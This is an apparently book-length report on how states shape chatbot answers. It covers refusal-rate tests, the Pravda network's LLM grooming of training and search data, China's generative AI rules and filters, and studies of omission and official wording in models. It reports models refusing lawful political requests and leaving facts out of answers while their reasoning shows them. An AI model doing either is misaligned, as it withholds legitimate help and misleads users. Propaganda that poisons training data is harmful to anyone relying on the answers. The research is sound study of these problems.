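| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
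| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek has to follow Chinese content rules, but those rules can't explain the gap for the American models. A company-wide policy doesn't explain it well either, since Google's two models behaved very differently.

The Board could not determine the cause. Some refusals cited foreign law, as when Gemini 3 Pro declined to violate Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy, and others cited danger. The Board also asked models whether there were good reasons to protest against each government. When models answered no, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk for restrictive governments, compared with 12% for permissive ones.

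Models' explanations are unreliable, but these suggest how the gap could arise without any contact between a government and a company. A developer might train its model not to put people in danger. Criticising the king is dangerous in Thailand because the state prosecutes people for it, so the model could learn to avoid criticising him, even for a user in Brisbane. A model trained this way would criticise a government less the more harshly that government punished its critics.

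Taiwan fits neither the legal explanation nor this one. People there can criticise the government freely, yet Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Anthropic's two models refused most often. Perhaps the models treat anything connected with Taiwan's dispute with China as sensitive.

The test has other limits. The Board chose the ten places deliberately, used only English, and queried the underlying models rather than the chatbots most people use. The gap didn't appear in every kind of request. Models declined to give a political opinion 41% of the time for both groups of governments, and they refused nearly all requests for material about violence. The Board's money comes from a trust that Meta funded, and one of the ten models was Meta's, but Meta had no role in the research.

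### Publishing for chatbots to find

Some text is written with chatbots in mind, though China's newspaper scripts probably were not. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual model, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently aimed more at AI models than at human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. An early audit cited in the paper found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses.

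Later audits have produced figures between 5% and 70%, largely because they used different kinds of questions. In an audit of four chatbots using 13 prompts, 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites (UTS, 2025). *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) covers nearly 90,000 responses from five leading models to 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda itself, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

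The think tank Demos tested five AI models on claims from a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. About one in six of the models' 3,000 answers supported the foundation's claims and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

The 70% figure comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by GDI, which tracks online disinformation. A data void is a topic that mainstream media don't cover, so a search finds only sites that promote a contested or false claim about it. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about such topics, and each repeated such a claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral stated it as fact in 48% and Claude in 28%. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian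 village of Volnoye, which it had not. The answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

Few people would ask a chatbot about Volnoye without having heard the story, but many use chatbots to check claims they have seen elsewhere. A newly invented story is a data void almost by definition, because newspapers rarely report that something did not happen. Someone who sees the story on social media and asks a chatbot whether it is true may therefore be told that it is. Greene and Shapiro's low averages are compatible with GDI's high figure, because these campaigns probably have little effect on ordinary answers but can distort what chatbots tell people who are checking a new rumour.

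Chatbots also cite outlets that are openly state media. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The Pravda network made up only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions.

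The answers were generally factual but rarely identified state-affiliated sources as such. The share of citations to these sources did not rise before the vote, and it was also high (20.9%) in Russian-language answers about Sweden's election. The researchers therefore think the high share mainly reflects how the assistants select sources in Russian, rather than a coordinated campaign. As in the study of China, the language of the question strongly affects how much state-controlled material shapes the answer.

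Some of this material may also end up in training text, where a company can't simply block it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, part of the US think tank the Atlantic Council, looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, the public web archive that CulturaX draws on. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab says this will "almost certainly" skew future models. That seems too confident, since each monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages and many developers filter them before training.

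DFRLab's own tests suggest success depends a lot on luck. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The archive had saved that article at least 17 times. It had also saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, built its pages in a way the archive's software could not read, so the archive stored them without their text.

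Developers and search services can filter out known propaganda sites, with mixed results. GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, which removed them almost completely from the results. The answers still agreed with the contested claims about as often as before (10 of 34 in one condition, 13 in the other), but the test was too small to detect a modest difference. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their training text. They also filtered Russian text by topic because Russians can get up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, though filtering can't restore what people were afraid to write.

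Companies have similar incentives to influence chatbots. Euronews (2026) describes generative engine optimisation, a fast-growing industry that tries to affect which sources AI models use.

### State power without an order

Chinese rules restrict what DeepSeek's models may say. In the other cases, there is no evidence that a state required the company to change its answers. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that neither the *Nature* study nor the Oversight Board's test shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American AI companies. Waight and colleagues themselves believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional.

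But unlike ordinary bias, this result has coercion behind it. A Chinese newspaper prints the official script because the central government tells it to, and censors remove much of what critics write. When someone in London asks ChatGPT in Chinese about the Communist Party, nobody has ordered OpenAI or the user to do anything, yet the answer partly reflects the government's order to the newspaper. The user also has a harder time judging the source than the newspaper's readers, who know which paper they are reading.

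In the Pravda network, a state-aligned group publishes on the open web, without any such order to the press, and hopes chatbots will find the material, much as a company does when it pays for generative engine optimisation. This is propaganda, and it comes closer to manipulation when the sites hide who is behind them.

The Grok episode is hard to classify for a different reason. Users would have seen the same replies whoever was behind the added line. If the employee acted alone, as xAI says, the company's controls failed. If Musk had wanted the line added, it would have been an owner's editorial choice, and if an official had asked for it, it would have been informal government pressure.

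The same test applies to governments that many readers will find more sympathetic. When a developer uses the EU's sanctions list to decide which websites its model learns from, a political decision affects the model's answers, even if no official told the developer to do so. This is still state influence, although its purpose is to keep out another state's propaganda, which is a good reason to judge it differently.

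If a government hasn't issued an order, a company has no demand to publish and a court has no order to strike down. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law or a government request has affected an answer. But a company can't disclose an influence it doesn't know about, so it would first have to look for one, for example by asking its model the same questions in several languages and about several governments.

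## How China approves and restricts AI outputs

A company in China that wants to offer a general-purpose chatbot to the public must first screen its training text, test the model on thousands of questions and satisfy officials who ask questions of their own. It must then keep filters running for as long as the service exists. The government gives these orders directly to the developer, whereas China's newspaper scripts reach foreign chatbots without any order to their developers.

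The main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English text under the title *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", twelve values, including patriotism and harmony, that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012. The article also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 9 holds the company responsible, as the producer, for whatever its chatbot writes, so it cannot blame the model or the user.

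### A duty that depends on influence

The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. The Chengdu company would not have to comply with them if only its own staff used the chatbot. Under Article 17, providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator.

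The Measures define neither phrase. Social mobilisation presumably means getting many people to act together, as in a boycott or protest. The duty therefore depends on how a service could affect a large public, regardless of what its owner intends. So the Chinese state regulates chatbots partly because it thinks they shape mass belief.

It took that view before researchers had published most of the experiments on AI persuasion. The British petition experiments later gave the view some support, at least on mobilisation. But Article 17 doesn't require officials to show that a particular chatbot persuades anyone.

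### Screening the training text

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical requirements for these broad duties. It took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its stated purpose includes supporting filing and testing, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

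The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content against core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
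| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Medical answers that are badly wrong or no help |

The company samples each source, such as a website, before collecting it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means anything in the first four groups, the company must not collect the source. It samples again after collection, and the same limit applies. An assessor later checks at least 10% of the records of these decisions.

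This rule excludes whole sources. If 6% of a Taiwanese newspaper's articles counted as harming China's national image, the company couldn't use the other 94% either, including sports coverage. Waight and colleagues found that Chinese training text already contains a lot of state-scripted news, and a rule like this probably raises its share by removing some of the alternatives. Under the standard, companies are also meant to combine foreign and domestic sources "reasonably", but no ratio is given. "Foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

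The company then filters all the data it has collected. People inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of filtered data (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% of those must be clean. Software inspects at least 10% of the total, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

Other checks concern ownership and consent:

- **Open datasets:** the licences of at least 10% of them.
- **Data the company gathered itself:** collection records for at least 1,000 items, plus another 100 items to make sure the owners had not forbidden collection.
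- **Purchased data:** at least 10% of the transaction records.
- **Users' conversations:** proof of permission for at least 10%, or 1,000 items.
- **Personal information:** consent or another legal basis for at least 1,000 items known to contain it, or 10% of them. Assessors repeat this check for sensitive personal information. They also search at least 4,000 items from the whole collection for each kind.

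A single violation in one of these samples is enough to fail, but up to 4% of the items that people inspect may contain banned content. The standard is therefore stricter, on paper, about privacy than about subversion. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the more stringent measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

The standard also covers the people who write and grade example answers during post-training. They must pass an assessment that includes knowledge of the relevant laws, and nobody may review their own work. An assessor checks this in at least ten sets of records. A reviewer must approve every example meant to make the model safer. Ordinary examples are spot-checked, and a batch becomes invalid if the check finds any banned content.

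### Keywords, test questions and refusals

The company next prepares four lists. The table below shows the 17 risks in the first two groups, core socialist values and discrimination.

| List | Minimum size | Minimum per category | Updated at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | 200 for each core-values risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly |
| Test questions | 2,000 | 50 for each of the 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
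| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 13 topics | Monthly |

The minimums per category account for only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords (8 × 200 + 9 × 100), so the company decides what the other 7,500 are about.

For the main test, the company draws at least 1,000 of the test questions and has people judge the answers, then repeats this with software as the judge. Both times, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's original output, before any filtering. A model that just passes could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions, and the company would need filters to catch them.

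The refusal test uses at least 300 questions from each of the last two lists. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of the others. On 300 questions from each list, a service that just passes would:

- refuse 285 of the forbidden questions and answer 15;
- answer 285 of the permitted questions and refuse 15.

A company would be unwise to aim for exactly these numbers, because a model's behaviour varies and the questions are a sample. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions on average has only about a 57% chance of refusing at least 285 of 300. If it is also exactly at the limit on permitted questions, its chance of passing both halves is about one in three. A model that refuses 97% of forbidden questions would pass that half about 98% of the time, but training a model to refuse more forbidden questions can also make it refuse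 more permitted ones.

The list of questions that the model must not refuse is the most unusual part of the standard. Without it, the safest way for a company to comply would be to have its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all. The 13 required topics include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. The Chengdu chatbot would presumably have to refuse to write a call to overthrow the government but explain how the National People's Congress works. Its explanation must not harm the national image, and the company must take steps to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception". So the company has to train the model to give acceptable answers on these subjects, as well as to refuse prohibited requests.

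### The regulator's own questions

The company writes all of these test questions itself, but officials also ask their own. PC Gamer's *China is dispatching crack teams of AI interrogators* cites a July 2024 Financial Times report that teams from the Cyberspace Administration were visiting AI companies' offices to question their models on politically sensitive topics. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* names ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI among the companies tested, and reports that officials also reviewed training data.

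Davies's *Communist AI?* recounts that one company's model failed the first round for reasons the company didn't understand, then passed after some "guessing and adjusting". A company that doesn't know why its model failed has an incentive to restrict more than officials object to. These accounts come from unnamed people at the companies and predate the national standard, which may have made the test more predictable.

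The Wall Street Journal reported in the same month that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, as quoted in *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. The standard's minimums of 2,000 and 500 are far lower. Officials may expect companies to exceed these minimums, so the difference doesn't prove that they have become more lenient.

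In December 2025, Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that specialised agencies had appeared to help AI companies pass a 2,000-question "ideological test". If these are the standard's test questions, "ideological" describes only some of them. The list must include at least 150 questions on subversion, national security and image, and separatism, but it also covers age discrimination and trade secrets. A research institute under the industry ministry has developed a much larger practice set, a safety benchmark with 400,000 Chinese prompts, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

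In practice, most models need the regulator's approval before the public may use them, though the Measures call this final step "filing". By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), up from 988 at the end of June, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The regulator announces how many services have passed but not how many have failed.

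A further 955 apps had registered with local offices, as products do when they only call a model the regulator has already approved. A bank that built its customer service tool on the Chengdu company's model would normally register this way. Both filed and registered products must display the name of the model they use and their filing or registration number. Foreign companies also file. Apple completed a filing in November for its AI features on tablets and laptops, according to a headline on Yicai's page *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

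If a company skips the approval process, regulators can order corrections, suspend the service or refer crimes for prosecution. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which can mean blocking it.

### Filters in the finished service

Once the Chengdu chatbot is public, its training alone will not keep every answer within the rules. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for a February 2026 security conference, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the filters that five Chinese services had put around their models. They wrote 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese censorship and asked each service all of them in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They ran all 240 versions five times in March 2025 and recorded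 the data passing between the browser and each company's servers, which showed when a filter had been triggered.

The services could block a conversation at three points:

1. **The question.** A filter checks what the user typed, and the model never gets to answer.
2. **The search.** The service stops before or after it fetches web pages.
3. **The answer.** The model starts writing, and a second filter checks the text as it appears. If the filter finds something banned, the service cuts the answer off or replaces it with an error message.

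The companies use these points very differently.

| Service | Company | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Where most blocks happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | Answer (79%) |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 | Answer (53%), after search (32%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | Answer (62%) |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | Question (74%) |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | Question (89%) |

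Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by filters, so Doubao's low number doesn't mean that it answers freely. A company can also train its model to decline a question or give the official account. Total refusal rates, which include questions the model itself declines, are a separate measurement.

When the question filter on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question, it did so in all five runs. All four services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts, as well as a question about "May 35th", a code Chinese internet users invented for 4 June, the date of the massacre. Three of the services each blocked the same questions in both scripts but a largely different set in English, so they may keep a separate list for each language. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed territory when they were asked in English but usually answered them in Chinese.

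Answer filters were much less predictable. They blocked 349 combinations of question and service at least once, but only 29 in all five runs. This makes sense because the question is the same every time, while the model words its answer differently and only sometimes uses a phrase that sets off the filter.

These filters can also block harmless text. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the model correctly replied that Xi Jinping is president and has significant influence through his position in the Communist Party. The service then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. A filter triggered by a leader's name will block praise and plain facts along with criticism. The standard limits refusals of permitted questions to 5%, partly to discourage such overblocking, but it took effect after the study.

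Web search makes a chatbot's answers harder for the company to control, because it brings in text that the company hasn't screened. Seven of the 33 websites that appeared most often in the services' search results, including Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, are inaccessible in mainland China. DeepSeek answered 22% of the time after completing a search and 88% when it skipped it. The search results may have put banned material into its answers, or DeepSeek may have searched more often on the most sensitive questions. Companies can also steer searches towards their own sites. Baidu-Chat returned a Baidu link 45% of the time, and 22% of Doubao's results came from Toutiao, a news platform that ByteDance also owns.

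Companies can update a keyword filter much faster than they can retrain a model. If a protest breaks out in Chengdu, a company can add the name of the street to its keyword list within minutes. The standard requires companies to update their keywords every week. Even a chatbot that runs entirely on a phone must have a keyword filter, keep safety logs and update its keyword list when the phone goes online.

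The standard also requires companies to suspend service to users who repeatedly type banned content, and to announce this in advance. In 2024, the reported limit was three improper questions in a row or five in a day, but the standard lets each company choose the number. Under the Interim Measures, a company that finds a user doing something illegal with its chatbot must keep records and report it to the authorities.

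The filters also affect people outside China. Ablove and colleagues found the same kinds of blocking in tests they ran in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, even though the Measures cover only the public in the mainland. All five services have changed since early 2025, so the table shows only how they worked then.

### Political control and consumer protection in the same documents

Many of the Chengdu company's duties would be familiar to a company in Europe. It needs consent to train on personal information. If it trains on conversations, users must be able to opt out easily, for example within four clicks of the main screen. It also has to handle copyright complaints, let parents limit their children's use, and stop children from buying services unsuitable for their age. These duties protect users or third parties, and a democratic government could adopt them without controlling political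 speech.

Three of the 31 risks are clearly political: inciting subversion, endangering national security or harming the national image, and undermining national unity or social stability. Restricting this content protects the state and the Party's hold on it. The standard groups these risks with terrorism and pornography as violations of core socialist values. It requires twice as many keywords for each risk in this group as for each kind of discrimination.

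Some rules could be used either to protect the public or to censor information. A ban on "false and harmful information" could stop a chatbot from recommending a fake cancer cure or helping a fraudster write an investment scam. It could also stop the chatbot from discussing a chemical spill that local officials deny. The outcome depends on who decides what is false, which in China is ultimately the government.

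It would be a mistake to judge these documents by only one kind of rule, because the standard includes privacy and child-protection rules as well as a ban on harming the national image. A company can't comply with only the protective rules, since the same approval process also covers the political ones. The same keyword library must also cover political content, obscenity and discrimination.

Officially, the Measures aim to promote the "healthy development" of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations (Article 1). Article 3 gives equal weight to development and security and calls for "tolerant and cautious" regulation. On this view, a chatbot that spreads separatism and one that leaks medical records are both unsafe products. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes the connection easier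 to draw. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang read the Measures as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content.

A government may reasonably want to protect people from a company that slants its chatbot, but the political rules protect them from influence in only one direction. A chatbot could use every technique from the persuasion experiments to build support for government policy without breaking any of the three political rules, whereas a sober argument for Taiwan's independence could break all three.

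### Rules for AI companions

In 2026, China added binding rules for chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. The Interim Measures for AI human-like interaction services, which five government bodies published on 10 April, took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of thinking to offer continuing emotional contact. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) that they exclude customer service, work assistants and ordinary question answering. The rules would cover the Chengdu chatbot only if the company added a feature such as a virtual girlfriend.

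Political bans apply here too, and they add to the list in the 2023 Measures illegal religious activity and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. Training data must conform to core socialist values.

Most of the other rules deal with dependence and harm:

- Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services.
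- If a user shows signs of addiction, the service must remind them that they are talking to an AI and alert them after every two hours of continuous use.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop and may not try to keep them talking.
- If a user appears suicidal or is about to lose a lot of money, the company must step in and contact their guardian or emergency contact.
- The company may not share users' conversations without consent unless the law allows it.

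A company must assess the safety of its service before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It sends the assessment report to the provincial regulator, and app stores must check that it has done so before listing the app. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), too small to matter to ByteDance or Alibaba, but regulators can also order a company to stop the service.

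*Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the large companies behind Doubao and Qwen moved before the deadline to disable the features that let people create their own human-like characters. They may have judged that checking millions of characters would cost more than the feature was worth. Only one of the 133 new filings listed in the regulator's announcement for September and October is for a companion service.

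Another 2026 regulation requires organisations whose AI work could raise ethical risks to set up review committees, and to involve outside experts in reviewing some systems that affect people's behaviour or emotions. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the draft, describes the reviews as a check that a technology does not endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order.

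The companion rules go further than the older ones by banning excessive flattery, encouraging dependence, and emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. In *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展*, a commentary in Legal Daily, Chen Zihan (2026) argues that content rules were not enough because a companion's messages can each be acceptable yet together manipulate the user and close off other views. Chen concludes that regulators have to look at how a company designs the companion's relationship with the user.

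Keyword lists can't solve this problem. In the tram example, no single remark about housebound pensioners would break a content rule. The new ban clearly covers an AI companion that uses a lonely man's affection to sell him virtual gifts, but it is much less clear whether it covers one that uses the same affection to make him more loyal to the government.

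## How output restrictions affect answers and beliefs

Chinese companies test their models against the national standard in private, so outsiders have to infer the effect of the rules from the models' answers. They usually ask Chinese and foreign models the same political questions. The best-known comparison is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by the political scientists Pan and Xu, published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026.

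Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions, nearly all asking the model to "tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation. They took the subjects from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They put each question to four Chinese and five American models, usually in 100 separate conversations.

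When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers, but this evidence is weaker. BaiChuan averaged 172 characters and GPT-3.5 more than 500, but part of this difference arises because refusals are short. In Pan and Xu's supplementary data, which exclude refusals, BaiChuan's average rises to 337. The Chinese models still wrote less on average, but most of the remaining gap comes from GPT-4o, which averaged nearly 1,000 characters. Meta's two Llama 2 models wrote less than DeepSeek.

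The results on errors are also mixed. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek failed this test about 22% of the time and the GPT models 6% to 10%, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did about as well as the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes by models with little training data on the subject.

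### Regulation or training text

A Chinese model may refuse a question because its developer is following state rules, or because the model was trained on censored text. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, found signs of influence from censored text in every model they tested. Pan and Xu made two comparisons to see whether training text could explain their results.

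The researchers first asked the same questions in English. If censored training text were the main cause, models should refuse much more often in Chinese, since Chinese censors have little control over English text. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

They then looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as China's charity law, Deng Xiaoping and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Baidu's censored search engine returns information on all of these subjects. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these questions, and the gap with the American models shrank. A model that was only less capable, or built for users with different tastes, should do badly on these questions too.

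The second comparison is good evidence against explanations based on capability or taste. It is weaker evidence against explanations based on training text, because censors also remove much more text about Tiananmen than about charity law. But a model trained on little text about a subject usually gives a vague or wrong answer, so frequent refusals suggest that someone trained it to refuse or added a filter.

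The timing also fits the explanation that regulation caused the refusals, since ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model released before the 2023 Measures took effect. But that is a single model, and its university origins might also explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation was the cause.

### Results from newer models

Most of these models date from 2023, and even the DeepSeek model is from early 2025. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

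| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese companies | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Three American companies (four models) | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, provided a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in a Chinese one. General caution can't explain the difference, because the same model received both requests. The experiment doesn't show whether regulation or training text made the models sensitive to China. The American models' refusals resemble those the Oversight Board found, which protected governments whose laws did not apply to the models.

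The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse to help people organise. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise support for the government, but only 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. This resembles what Gary King, Pan and Margaret Roberts found on Chinese social media, where censors left up a lot of criticism but removed posts that might lead to collective action. It also fits the Measures' reference to "social mobilization".

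Still, 42% is a high refusal rate for plain criticism. In a separate test, three of the four Chinese models correctly classified such criticism as not mobilising anyone 95% of the time, so they could tell the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may restrict more than they need to because letting something forbidden through is worse for them than refusing something harmless.

Chinese models also differ greatly from one another. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's QwQ-32B 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 tends to censor. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, though its other answers may have been incomplete or inaccurate.

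Restrictions in a Chinese model do not always carry over to models trained on its answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a test in which the American company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model's output stated that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's output stated that there was. CTGT tested only this pair of models, and its training examples were meant to teach financial reasoning.

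### Refusal, omission, official wording and false statements

A restriction can affect an answer in at least four ways, and each needs its own measurement.

| Outcome | Example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Kimi declines to help with a petition in China | Search short answers for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" |
| Omission | DeepSeek describes friendly relations when asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry has ever criticised China | Compare the answer with a list of expected facts, or with the model's own reasoning |
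| Official wording | A model calls a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center" | Have people or another model compare the answer with the government's position |
| False statement | A model calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist | Compare the answer with established facts |

The Estonian example comes from the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*. One answer can combine several of these outcomes. For example, calling a detention facility a training centre uses official wording, leaves out the detention and may be false.

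Omission is the hardest to measure, because every answer leaves something out. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine small models that can describe images, mostly on photographs of sensitive people and events. About 85% of the answers missed an expected fact or contained an error, and the two non-Chinese models did slightly worse than the seven Chinese ones. Many of these models probably didn't recognise the picture, and an omission is evidence of censorship only if the model would otherwise have included the fact.

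Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning it writes out before answering. They asked it in Chinese about 646 topics on which China had censored articles. For 12 topics (1.9%), it produced nothing or an error message. For another 72 (11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic's key terms but the answer contained none of them. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to China. The method is crude, though, since an answer can repeat every key term and still leave out the most important fact.

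A government's official wording can appear even in answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, put 40 questions about each of 36 countries to Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia and then described China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

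Across the ten worst-affected topics, material about China replaced much or all of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Chinese. On these topics, GLM-5's rate rose from 8% in English to 62% in Chinese, while Qwen 3.5's stayed at about 14%. Across all 40 topics, fewer than one English answer in ten had the problem, and answers about food or geography almost never did. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and reached the models through another company's service, which may have affected the answers.

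CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found a similar difference between languages. Its *Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The Estonian and American agencies both work for governments with an interest in warning people about Chinese AI, but CEIAS's results support their findings.

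Language may matter more than Pan and Xu's refusal rates suggest. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese but only 2% in English. They sent the user to official channels or added so many qualifications that the answer was of little help, and counting only refusals would have missed these deflections.

Some Chinese models seem to be replacing refusals with official wording. Yang and colleagues compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen image models, released between August 2024 and November 2025. The share of answers that favoured the government's account rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 5.4% and 2.0%, then rose to 4.6%.

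The rise is large, but the exact percentages are uncertain. Human experts often disagreed about which answers favoured the government, and the AI judge missed more than half of those that most of the experts identified. The four models also differ in size and design. Still, one would expect a shift like this from rules that limit refusals while requiring acceptable answers.

### What a user can notice

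When a chatbot refuses to discuss something, the user can see the refusal and rephrase the question or look elsewhere. But an answer that leaves information out gives no sign of the omission. Someone who reads that Estonia and China have friendly relations would notice that the Estonian criticism is missing only if they already knew about it.

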